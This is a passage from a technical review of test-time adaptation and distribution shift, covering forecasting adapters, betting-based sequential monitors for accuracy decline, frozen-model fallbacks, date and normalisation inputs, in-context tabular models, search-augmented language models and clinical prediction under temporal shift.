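The conflict with the audit is smaller when the forecaster and data sets are the same. The table compares results for PatchTST, using the shortest horizon in each paper. A minus sign means adaptation lowered the frozen model's error.

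| Adapter | Data set | Jeon and colleagues, 96 steps | Fentazi and colleagues, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | ETTm1 | −3.8% | −8.0% |
| TAFAS | ETTh2 | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| TAFAS | Weather | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| PETSA | ETTm1 | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| PETSA | ETTh2 | 0.0% | +5.0% |
| PETSA | Weather | −0.5% | +20.1% |

For TAFAS, the results differ by a few percentage points. The serious disagreements are about PETSA and about Electricity.

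Access to partly observed labels does not seem to explain them. The audit also allowed training on such labels, and Wang and colleagues still found gains when they used only matured labels. In their tests, TAFAS, PETSA and FAC generally beat the frozen model. With PatchTST on ETTm1 at 96 steps, for example, TAFAS lowered the error by 5% and FAC by 13%. Wang and colleagues also compared the original TAFAS with a version restricted to matured labels in 20 settings on ETTh1, a similar electricity transformer series. The original did slightly better in 13 of them, and the largest difference was 2.5%.

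The data split is a more likely cause, especially for Electricity. Jeon and colleagues trained on 70% of that series, while the audit used 25%. In the audit, the frozen model's error of 4.76 means that it typically missed by more than two standard deviations of the training data, and repeating the last value missed by more than eight. A few customers whose use was low or steady during the training period probably account for most of this error. Errors this large also produce very large gradient steps. In the audit's tests of simple correctors, every version trained by plain gradient descent diverged on Electricity. With the longer training period, the frozen iTransformer's error averaged only 0.18, so an adapter had much smaller errors to correct.

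The forecast horizon probably matters too. DBCM's average gain grew from 4.2% at 96 steps to 8.9% at 720, and TAFAS's grew from 2.8% to 5.5%. If the same trend holds below 96 steps, gains at the audit's 24-step horizon should be even smaller.

Tuning could explain some of the rest. Jeon and colleagues tuned every adapter with the procedure from the TAFAS paper, while the audit used the settings released with the code and did not adjust them for each data set. But Wang and colleagues also used released settings where they could, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

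DynaTTA's results are the hardest to reconcile. It was the best of the four adapters on ETTm1 in the audit, but Jeon and colleagues found that it raised iTransformer's error on that dataset from 0.376 to 0.801 at 96 steps. They report problems reproducing the official code, which has 15 settings to choose. The audit used another copy of the code and fixed an error that stopped it from running on current software. The two papers also tested DynaTTA with different forecasters. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

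Some of Jeon and colleagues' results support the audit's finding that adaptation helps most when the frozen model is poor. They tested Chronos, a general forecaster trained on many other series. On ETTm1 at 96 steps, DBCM cut its error from 1.517 to 0.386, but a frozen iTransformer trained on ETTm1 scored 0.376. Adaptation roughly made up for Chronos's lack of training on ETTm1, which is useful when no specialised model exists.

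Severe artificial changes to the test data did not increase the benefit of DBCM. It lowered DLinear's average error by 6.0% when Jeon and colleagues added trends, cycles, sudden jumps and noise, compared with 7.3% on the original data.

The gains over frozen models do not show that these adapters are the best way to use the labels. Jeon and colleagues' comparisons, for instance, include neither a closed-form corrector nor the rule of repeating an earlier value. The audit shows that adding either one to a comparison can change the conclusion.

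### Exchange rates

The main evidence on financial series in these papers comes from a set of eight daily exchange rates. Exchange rates have no stable average to return to, and on a standard test of this, they were the least stable of Jeon and colleagues' data sets. DBCM also made its largest gains on them, reducing error by about 12% on average, compared with about 5% on the other five data sets.

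Much of this comes from the 720-day horizon, where the gains ranged from 13% to 35% depending on the forecaster. Wang and colleagues left out that horizon because no batch of 720-day forecasts matures before the test data end. Jeon and colleagues used the same split. If their batches were similar in size, DBCM had no fully matured labels to learn from at this horizon, and its gains came from partly observed forecasts and from revising the days that remained. The test period also fits only about two non-overlapping forecasts of this length, so the results from six forecasters provide much less evidence than six independent tests would.

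The results at shorter horizons are more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that, when the methods used only true values that had already arrived, FAC lowered DLinear's error at 336 days by 9%, compared with 7% for TAFAS and 4% for PETSA.

Jeon and colleagues tested DynaME, a method that keeps training the whole forecaster, and it did worse than the frozen iTransformer at three of the four horizons. At 336 days, its error was 0.365, compared with 0.338 for the frozen model and 0.284 for DBCM.

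Results on exchange rates can also depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. Jeon and colleagues ran DBCM a second time under COSA's procedure, which they consider leaky. With the same adapter, forecaster (iTransformer) and data, the error at 720 days fell from 0.818 to 0.598. The frozen model's error was 0.943, so the apparent gain from adaptation rose from 13% to 37%.

Neither paper's main results include a forecast that repeats the latest exchange rate, a baseline known to be hard to beat for currencies. The gains show that adaptation improved these networks, but a trader would also need to know whether the adapted forecasts beat that baseline.

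## Detecting decline in frozen and adapting models

A frozen model can lose accuracy without any visible sign, and an adapting model's updates can also make it less accurate. Both therefore need a monitor, a procedure that raises an alarm when the model may have become too inaccurate to use.

An adapting model is harder to monitor than a frozen one because it changes during monitoring. Tent, for example, raises confidence as it adapts, so an alarm that responds to falling confidence may never go off. A model that learns from its errors can also bring them back down before a monitor has collected enough evidence of a change.

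### Sequential tests as bets

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 60 days in which nothing changes is 95%. A sequential test limits this chance however long monitoring lasts.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a simple version for image classifiers. For each new image, let $u$ be the share of source images whose predictions had lower entropy. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

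$$1 + \varepsilon\,(u - 0.5),$$

where $\varepsilon$ lies between −2 and 2. The gambler must choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing $u$, and a positive value is a bet that entropy has risen. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a $u$ of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and a $u$ of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.

In a fair game, wealth that starts at 1 has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. Twelve values of 0.8 in a row would raise the wealth to 23. The inequality applies only if the game is fair when nothing has changed, and it doesn't determine how quickly the test will detect a real change.

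### Estimating the error rate without labels

Entropy can change without any loss of accuracy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a rise in the error rate itself. The test tracks the average error of all successive versions of the model since deployment and raises an alarm when this average is clearly higher than the source model's original error plus a tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed an earlier version in 2022 for a fixed model with labelled data. The new version needs no labels from the test stream.

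The method counts a prediction as uncertain if the probability of its top class is below a threshold. Some uncertain predictions are correct, so the method subtracts the share that were uncertain but correct on labelled source data:

$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; \text{uncertain share now} \;-\; \text{uncertain but correct share on source data}.$$

If 30% of predictions are now uncertain, and 5% of predictions on source data were uncertain but correct, the error rate is at least 25%. The actual test also allows for sampling error.

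This bound assumes that the share of predictions that are uncertain but correct has not grown by more than the share that are confident but wrong, which cannot be checked without labels. The true error equals the uncertain share, minus the uncertain but correct share, plus the confident but wrong share. Suppose the model becomes underconfident, so that 20% of its predictions are uncertain but correct, 10% are uncertain and wrong, and none are confident but wrong. The true error is then 10%, but the formula still gives 25%.

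When the model is confidently wrong, the bound remains valid but is too low. Concept drift that doesn't change the inputs doesn't change the model's uncertainty either, so the alarm may not go off however many predictions are wrong. The guarantee limits only the probability of false alarms, which the researchers capped at 20% in their experiments.

As the model adapts, the method runs each updated version on 1,000 labelled source images and chooses a new threshold. In tests with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, the alarm went off within 25 steps on ImageNet images with the heaviest noise and stayed silent on undamaged images. It also detected the loss of accuracy on Yearbook. On FMoW-Time, the error rose but stayed within the five-point tolerance, and the alarm correctly stayed silent.

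The monitor also raised an alarm shortly after a collapse, which Schirmer and colleagues caused by setting Tent's learning rate so high that the model soon assigned every image to one class. The labelled source images probably made this detection possible, because a collapsed model misclassifies them too, and the method then chooses a threshold that counts nearly every prediction as uncertain.

The method was less reliable for models that change little or not at all. For T3A and STAD, the bound was too loose to raise an alarm under severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype tightened the bound. For the frozen model on the noisiest images, the assumption failed throughout the stream because a frozen model keeps its original threshold.

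Averaging error over the whole period since deployment also delays detection. If a model's error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 40%, the average takes more than 330 further batches to pass 25%, even with every label available.

### Letting the test drive adaptation

Bar and colleagues use the bet to decide how far to adapt. Their method, POEM, adjusts the normalisation layers so that the entropies of test predictions have the same distribution as those on source data. The current bet turns an image's value $u$ into a target,

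$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon u^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\right)u.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $u = 0.8$, the target is 0.72, so POEM takes a gradient step to move the prediction's entropy from the 80th percentile of the source values towards the 72nd. If entropies are too low, $\varepsilon$ becomes negative and the step makes the prediction less confident, which Tent never does. If nothing has changed, $\varepsilon$ stays near zero, so the target is close to the current value and the model hardly changes. POEM also filters and weights images by entropy, as EATA does.

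On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet-C images, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA raised it to 64.1%. With a group-normalised ResNet-50, accuracy was 38.9% for POEM, 38.6% for EATA and 25.5% for Tent, compared with 31.4% for the frozen model. On uncorrupted images, every method kept roughly the original accuracy, but POEM changed the parameters and the calibration least.

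POEM assumes that there is no concept drift. A change in class frequencies alone can trigger needless adaptation, since predictions for some classes have higher entropy than for others. As POEM restores the original distribution of entropies, the gambler's wealth stops growing whether or not the predictions have become correct, so the same test cannot confirm that the adaptation worked.

### False alarms from overlapping forecasts

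In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback loop in forecasting. They ran three pretrained forecasters with frozen weights (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) on the same five data streams as Fentazi and colleagues' delay audit. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps.

The adapter was a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time. It multiplies each forecast by a slope and adds an intercept, with a separate pair for each of the 96 steps. Forecast errors update the slopes and intercepts, and the updates are larger when the estimates are more uncertain. The monitor uses the same errors. For each forecast, it adds up the squared errors relative to their expected size, ranks the total among earlier totals, and bets on the ranks.

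Ville's inequality applies here only if the totals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecasts issued at consecutive steps break this condition because they share 95 of their 96 true values. A single unusual reading enters 96 totals in a row, so the gambler wins repeatedly on one event.

Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where nothing changed and the scorer was given the true process. When each forecast had independent noise, the wealth crossed the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the test broke ties, in line with the 5% limit. When the true values overlapped, it crossed the threshold in 58 or 59 of 60. Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap and restores the guarantee for this scorer.

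An adapter can also cause false alarms if monitoring begins while it is still learning how noisy the data are. In a second simulation, also without drift, the totals rose gradually as the filter's noise estimate settled, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. A longer warm-up period removed these alarms.

On the five real streams, the standard version of the test crossed its threshold in all 180 saved runs with the adapter. It also did so in all 45 runs on the frozen forecasters' errors, so these alarms do not require adaptation. Some of them may have reflected genuine changes, since real streams are never perfectly stable, but a monitor that always raises an alarm does not help an operator decide when to act.

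The alarms also did harm, because each one increased the filter's uncertainty about its corrections and so made it change them faster. The table gives mean squared errors on the weather stream when labels arrive only after the full 96 steps. The ranges cover three runs.

| Forecaster | Frozen | Adapter without monitor | Adapter with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 8.32–9.14 |
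| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.18–1.23 |

On the other four streams, the monitor raised the adapter's error by 0.01 to 0.20 on average.

### A frozen copy as a reference

Using only every 96th forecast reduces the false alarms but leaves the monitor with little evidence. To test whether it could still detect a lasting change, Han and colleagues shifted all the true values by a fixed amount for the last 40% of each test. In every stream except weather, the adapter's totals rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times their usual level during the first 96 steps. Over the next 96 steps, they fell to between 0.2 and 1.2 times the usual level because the filter had learned the shift. A monitor that takes one total every 96 steps therefore receives at most one unusual value.

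The frozen forecasters do not learn the shift, and their totals stayed at 14 to 17 times the usual level for at least 2,000 steps. A related betting test, designed to detect when a change begins, raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs using the frozen forecasters' errors and in none using the adapter's errors. A live version that monitored the frozen copy to the end of each stream raised an alarm after the change in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 when there was no change. With delayed labels, the median wait was 501 steps, or about three weeks of hourly readings. This test has no valid guarantee either, because the frozen forecasters' errors are also related over time.

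The experiment probably makes the frozen copy's signal look stronger than it would be in use. The researchers changed the true values but reused stored forecasts, so the frozen forecasters never received the shifted values as inputs. A forecaster with the new level in its input window might adjust its forecasts to match, making its errors smaller and the change harder to detect.

An adapter can have small errors because it has adjusted to a real change or because it has learned to reproduce a fault in the data. After the shift, the Kalman adapter's error was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on the four streams other than weather. If a faulty meter had caused the shift, the adapter's errors would have been just as small.

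### A frozen copy as a fallback

Comparing an adapting model with a frozen copy also shows whether adaptation helps. Han and colleagues made this comparison on the original data under two feedback schemes that a working system could use. In one, the adapter waits until all 96 true values for a forecast are available. In the other, it compares each new value with the 96 earlier forecasts of it. The adapter did worse than the frozen model in all 15 comparisons under the first scheme and in 14 of 15 under the second, with median errors 60% and 34% higher. It did better in 12 of 15 when it received the true values earlier than they would be available in practice.

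The adapter lost partly because it forgot old data too quickly. A longer memory reduced the median losses to 5% and 15%. The result does not apply to all adapters. ORCA, a published method that learns to predict a forecaster's errors, beat the frozen model in all 12 comparisons outside the weather stream with fully delayed labels, cutting the error by 5% to 29%. It had more information than the Kalman adapter, including the recent readings used for each forecast. Its errors also set off the standard test in all 45 runs, so an adapter that improves forecasts can still have an unreliable monitor.

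Instead of choosing between the two models, a system can combine their forecasts and give the adapter the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{-\eta C_A}}{e^{-\eta C_A} + e^{-\eta C_F}},$$

where $C_A$ and $C_F$ are the total past losses of the adapter and the frozen model, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight responds. With fully delayed labels, the mixture's error on unaltered data was within 0.3% of the frozen model's at the median and at most 18% higher. After the artificial shift, it kept most of the adapter's advantage on the other four streams. On weather, where the adapter's error was 2 to 36 times the frozen model's, the mixture's was at most 18% higher. This was the researchers' second design, and their first had raised the error on unaltered data to almost ten times the frozen model's in the worst case.

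Neither the mixture nor the alarm can distinguish a real change from false labels. After an alarm, Han and colleagues tried either pausing the adapter's updates while still using its forecasts or switching to the frozen model, each for 480 steps. With fully delayed labels, switching cut the error by 30% when a block of labels was false but doubled it after a lasting change. Pausing the updates raised the error by 10% in the first case and 3% in the second. The right response depends on why the labels changed, and someone may have to inspect the meter to find out.

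Keeping a frozen copy adds little overhead in forecasting, because an adapter of this kind already needs the frozen model's forecast as its input. With methods such as Tent, the system must store the original parameters and run every image through the network twice. Without labels, comparing the two sets of predictions can show that the versions disagree, but not which is right. Under concept drift, the two versions may continue to agree even when both are wrong.

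## Fixed weights with fresh inputs

A model with fixed weights can respond to change if each case comes with information about the present, such as the date, the recent average and spread of a series, or a set of recent examples or documents. The model learns how to use this information during training. EuroSCORE has no such input, so the same patient record gave the same estimate in 2001 and in 2011.

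### Conditioning on the date

Adding the date as one more column rarely works well, because every future date lies outside the range that the model trained on. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, instead describe a date $t$ by its position in repeating cycles:

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right),\quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right),\qquad k = 1, 2, \dots,$$

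where $T$ is a year, a month, a week or a day. A trained layer combines these waves into a temporal embedding, a list of numbers that represents the date. An optional extra number records how far along the timeline the date lies. With $T$ set to a week, noon on any Friday gives the same values, so the model can apply what it learned from past Fridays to future ones.

Cai and Ye tested the date embedding on TabReD, a benchmark of eight tables of dated records on subjects such as insurance, delivery times and weather. Across three neural networks, the embedding improved scores by an average of 0.54% over the same networks without a date. Entering the date as a single number lowered scores by 0.05%, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on lowered them by 0.39%.

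Changing how the data was split between training and validation helped about four times as much. Earlier tests on TabReD had set aside the newest training data for validation. When Cai and Ye trained on the newest data and validated on older data, scores rose by an average of 2.18% across eleven methods. The resulting models were still ordinary frozen models, with a later training cut-off.

The same researchers later used the date to change how a model reads each column. A salary of 50,000 may be high in one decade and average in another. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), a small network turns the date embedding into three numbers for each column $i$, which transform its value $x_i$:

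$$\tilde x_i = \gamma_i(t)\,\mathrm{YJ}\bigl(x_i;\lambda_i(t)\bigr) + \beta_i(t).$$

Here $\gamma_i$ changes the scale and $\beta_i$ shifts the values. YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which for non-negative values is $((x+1)^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. It leaves these values unchanged when $\lambda = 1$ and compresses large ones when $\lambda < 1$. For example, if typical salaries doubled, halving $\gamma_i$ would let the rest of the model treat 80,000 as it used to treat 40,000.

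Modulation improved a plain neural network (an MLP) by an average of 2.09% on TabReD. Two-thirds of that gain came from one house-price data set, where the error fell by 11%. The average gain on the other seven data sets was 0.8%. Even on house prices, the modulated network did worse than XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard decision-tree methods that received no date embedding.

The results for TabM, a stronger network, are more useful to a developer choosing a model. Modulation improved its scores by about 0.6% on average and gave it the best average rank of all the methods tested. Modulated TabM beat CatBoost, the best method without a date embedding, on five of the eight data sets and tied with it on one.

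Small gains are unsurprising, because a date does not measure current conditions. If salaries rose throughout the training period and then fell in a recession, the model would still correct for a rise.

### Normalising by recent values

A forecaster can measure the present level of a series directly from its input window. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) does this in three steps. It subtracts the window's mean $\mu_x$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_x$, passes the result through the network $f$, and then reverses the scaling:

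$$\hat y = \sigma_x\, f\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right) + \mu_x.$$

Suppose electricity demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the latest reading is 120. The network receives this reading as 2. If it returns 1.5 for the next hour, the forecast is 115. If demand later doubles, the mean, standard deviation and latest reading become 200, 20 and 240. The network again receives 2 and returns 1.5, so the forecast is 230.

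These values come from one window, unlike batch statistics, so other test cases cannot affect the forecast. The network also trains with the normalisation in place. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) reports that almost all recent forecasting models use RevIN. Many frozen forecasters in adaptation experiments therefore probably already correct for changes in level.

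Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, compared RevIN with standard normalisation, which uses one mean and standard deviation from the training data. They trained PatchTST to predict the next 24 steps from the previous 168. RevIN cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 on electricity use and from 2.35 to 1.31 on solar power, but raised it from 6.51 to 7.30 on road traffic. The test covered new customers or sensors as well as new dates, so some of the gains came from handling differences between series rather than change over time. The traffic series differed little from one another or over time, which may explain why RevIN did not help there.

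The original RevIN also has a trained scale and shift, which made almost no difference in these tests. Calculating the training loss before reversing the scaling helped more, lowering the electricity error from 0.93 to 0.59.

RevIN cannot correct for a change in how the future depends on the past. It can also remove useful information. A battery charging from 20% to 30% and one charging from 85% to 95% produce the same normalised input, but the second will soon stop charging.

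### Labelled examples as context

Some recent models for tabular data take a whole labelled table as input. TabPFN, one of the first, is a transformer pretrained on millions of simulated tables. To classify a new row, it receives that row and the labelled rows as context, and returns a prediction without training on the table.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changes the simulated tables so that the model learns to handle drift. Each table comes from a random causal model, a network of variables that influence one another. A second random model takes the time as input and changes the strength of some of those influences. The transformer receives labelled rows from earlier periods, each with its period number, and learns to predict the labels of rows from later periods. Its weights stay fixed after training on about 31 million such tables.

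The table gives results, in percent, on later data for 8 synthetic and 10 real data sets. The baselines include the original TabPFN and tuned tree-based methods, and each column shows whichever baseline was best on that measure. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Data and model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
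| Synthetic, best baseline | 66.5 | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 75.4 | 84.4 | 12.6 |
| Real, best baseline | 71.2 | 82.0 | 8.3 |
| Real, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 73.6 | 82.2 | 6.2 |

The gains were much larger on synthetic data, where the shifts were stronger and may have been more like those in pretraining. On real data, AUC rose by 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error, but accuracy and calibration improved more clearly.

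In these tests, the context stopped at the cut-off date, so the model had to extrapolate. A deployed system can instead keep adding new rows as their labels arrive. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* that the problem then changes from updating the model to managing its context.

*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed-weight models with methods that keep updating their parameters, on nine streams of labelled data. The fixed-weight models had a context of up to 1,000 rows, and each true label arrived immediately after the prediction. TabFM, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 86.9% accuracy when its context held the latest rows, compared with 80.3% for the best continually updated ensemble of decision trees. More elaborate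 rules for choosing which rows to keep did not improve accuracy when labels arrived immediately.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN averaged 83.8% in this comparison, against 80.5% for the original TabPFN, which has the same size and architecture. Two of its largest gains were on real streams, so pretraining on simulated drift can help on real data. The original TabPFN was barely ahead of the best tree ensemble, a weaker result than in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and Xing, 2025), where TabPFN with a sliding memory consistently beat ensembles of one type of decision tree.

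These systems need true labels, which Tent does not, and their accuracy fell when labels arrived late. But they avoid Tent's feedback loop because they never learn from their own predictions. They are also slow. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per row on a graphics processor, while the best tree ensemble took about 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Keeping only the latest rows also discards information that may become useful again. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and Cui (2026) store old contexts and reuse one when the conditions it came from return. On real streams, this policy had the highest average accuracy of those they compared.

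### Recent cases for a frozen forecaster

Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-Bolt and Sundial similarly forecast a new series from its latest values, without further training. A window of 512 hourly readings covers about three weeks, and the model cannot use older readings.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FreshCast*, add a memory that keeps the older values. The forecaster stays frozen, and the system works as follows:

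1. It stores each new observation as it arrives.
2. For each forecast, it finds past cases from the same time of day or week, and other periods whose shape resembles the latest readings. It uses only cases whose outcomes are already known.
3. It takes what followed each case. For cases chosen by shape, it rescales those values to the current level and spread.
4. A small network, trained before deployment, weights the cases by features such as their similarity and age. Their weighted average is the memory's forecast, $r$.
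5. The final forecast mixes $r$ with the frozen model's forecast $f$:

$$\hat y = f + w\,(r-f), \qquad w = \frac{\sum (y-f)(r-f)}{\sum (r-f)^2}.$$

The researchers calculate the weight $w$ on validation data, limit it to between 0 and 1, and then keep it fixed. If $f$ is 100, $r$ is 110 and the true value $y$ is 106, that case alone would give a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 gives the frozen model's forecast.

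FreshCast lowered the mean squared error of Chronos-Bolt by 9.7% and of Sundial by 6.9%, compared with the same models without the memory. He and colleagues also tested ten forecasters trained on the target series, using seven data sets, several horizons and up to three window lengths. FreshCast lowered the error in 782 of 812 settings and raised it in 10.

The average reduction was 14.0% with a 96-step window but only 5.7% with a 720-step window. A longer window already contains much of what the memory would add, so a developer should try lengthening the window before building a memory.

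Most of the benefit came from data recorded after training. With iTransformer and a 96-step window, the growing memory cut the error by 12.6%, but by only 0.7% when He and colleagues stopped adding observations at the end of training. Six methods that update parameters during use, including the adapters TAFAS and COSA, had effects on the same model's error ranging from a 5.8% reduction to a 1.9% increase.

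However, the fixed weight can become outdated. In the worst setting, the weight chosen on validation data was 0.87, while the best weight on the test data would have been 0.24, and FreshCast raised the error by 3%.

### Language models with search

A language model's training data also end at a cut-off date, and web search can supply later documents. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or a drug's label. They gave models a statement containing either the old or the new fact and asked whether it was accurate.

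Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right 55.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. With its own web search, it was right 97.5% of the time. Both figures exclude cases where the model declined to answer, which happened more often without search. Accuracy rose from 46–58% to 77–94% for six open-weight configurations when they were all given the same stored search results.

Finding a current document did not guarantee a current answer. When asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna searched once, opened no page and said yes, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. On 50 claims about athletes' former clubs, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to search for the right page, and none when the researchers put that page in the prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

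### Are these systems still frozen?

An ordinary frozen model computes $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ are the weights and $x$ is the case. A model that also takes a context computes $f_\theta(x, c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context at time $t$. Its prediction for the same $x$ can change whenever $c_t$ does, even though $\theta$ is fixed.

Verma and colleagues measured how much this matters by running TabICL, another pretrained tabular model, with fixed weights and varying how often its context received new rows. The table gives accuracies in percent.

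| Stream | Every row | Every 10 rows | Every 100 rows | Every 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which household produced a day's electricity readings | 90.6 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| Rain at a weather station | 81.8 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Simulated loans, abrupt changes | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 91.7 |
| Simulated data, old rules return | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 73.7 |

On the household data, a validation result of 90.6% would be a poor guide to the same model's accuracy with an older context. The system's accuracy can therefore change after validation even though the weights stay the same.

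The claim holds better for models that use only the date or normalisation. Their behaviour is a fixed function of their inputs, so a developer can test in advance how they will respond, for example by entering next year's date or doubling every value in a window. These tests do not show whether the response will be right. Such a model also fits the FDA's description of a locked algorithm, because the same input, including the date or window, always gives the same result.

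A growing memory is different because nobody can test its future contents. A system with such a memory is locked only if the whole memory counts as input, which would make "locked" almost meaningless. FreshCast keeps its forecaster frozen, but its memory still counts as test-time learning under Niu and colleagues' definition.

Freezing the memory as well would restore fixed behaviour, but in He and colleagues' tests it removed most of the gain. A developer can instead save dated copies of the context alongside the weights to reproduce an old prediction or return to an earlier state. If the model uses live web search, the operator also needs to save the search results, because an answer can change when someone edits a page or the search engine ranks it differently.

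## Clinical prediction and rules on changing a deployed model

A hospital can sometimes keep an old model working by repairing its inputs. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system, and the new software gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate went from code 211 to 220045. A model that used code 211 for heart rate then received no heart rate data for any new patient.

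Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how changes in health records over time affect models that predict death in intensive care from a patient's first 24 hours there. They used 21,877 stays and gave the models either 181 raw measurements or 68 clinical groups defined by hand. Each group combined codes for the same quantity, such as the old and new heart-rate codes or three kinds of glucose test.

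The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers retrained every model each year on all earlier data. The largest drop is the fall in AUC from the first test year to the worst later year. The last two models are recurrent networks.

| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
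| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not protect the models that used raw codes, probably because nearly all their training examples still had the old codes just after the change. GRU-D, which is designed for missing data, began to recover after about two years of new records, but most of the others did not recover quickly.

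A hospital can map the new codes only once they exist, but it can do so on the day the software changes, because matching two codes for heart rate requires no patient outcomes and doesn't change the model's weights. The mapping corrects only for a change in how staff record measurements, so it would not help if treatment had improved.

Shuffling the records hid much of the problem. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on shuffled records but averaged 0.76 on records in date order.

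### Adaptation with unlabelled patients

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* covers later records from the same hospital. The researchers predicted death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis for patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. They compared ordinary training on records from 2008 to 2016 with methods that look for patterns common to every period. They also tried methods that use unlabelled records from up to 1,500 of the 2017 to 2019 patients to train the network to give old and new patients similar internal features.

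Some of these models did slightly better than models trained the ordinary way, and others did slightly worse. Robust training also had mixed results on Wild-Time's hospital tasks. The table shows errors per 100 patients for sepsis, the task with the largest shift, when the alarm goes off at 10% risk.

| Training data | Missed cases, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
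| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding six years of labelled data prevented two missed cases and three false alarms. Using data from the unlabelled patients then prevented one more false alarm. Some of the benefit of the labelled data may come from having more patients, as well as more recent ones.

Matching the features of old and new patients can also remove useful information. If more of the new patients are seriously ill, their average features should differ from those of earlier patients. The share of patients who stayed more than three days rose from 29.8% in 2008–2010 to 35.2% in 2017–2019. Tuning mostly selected settings that gave the matching little influence, and stronger settings did not improve the results.

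These methods adapt a model before deployment, whereas Tent changes it during use. Tent also needs normalisation layers, which logistic regression and random forests do not have. The evidence against Tent-style updates in clinical prediction is therefore indirect.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* that clinicians rarely accept adaptation because they cannot see what it keeps or discards. Their method, ExtraCare, separates the features that predict an outcome from those that distinguish one patient population from another. It links both to medical concepts, so a clinician can check whether adaptation has discarded something important. But ExtraCare assumes that only the inputs have changed, so its explanations may not reveal that a test or diagnosis now means something different.

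### How often last year's model falls behind

Researchers may have studied sepsis and the 2008 software change because they are striking cases. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) looked for shifts across 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

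For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. They counted a shift only if the newer model was better by a margin that was both statistically significant and large enough. As with the transfer ratio, data that only became harder to predict would not count as a shift.

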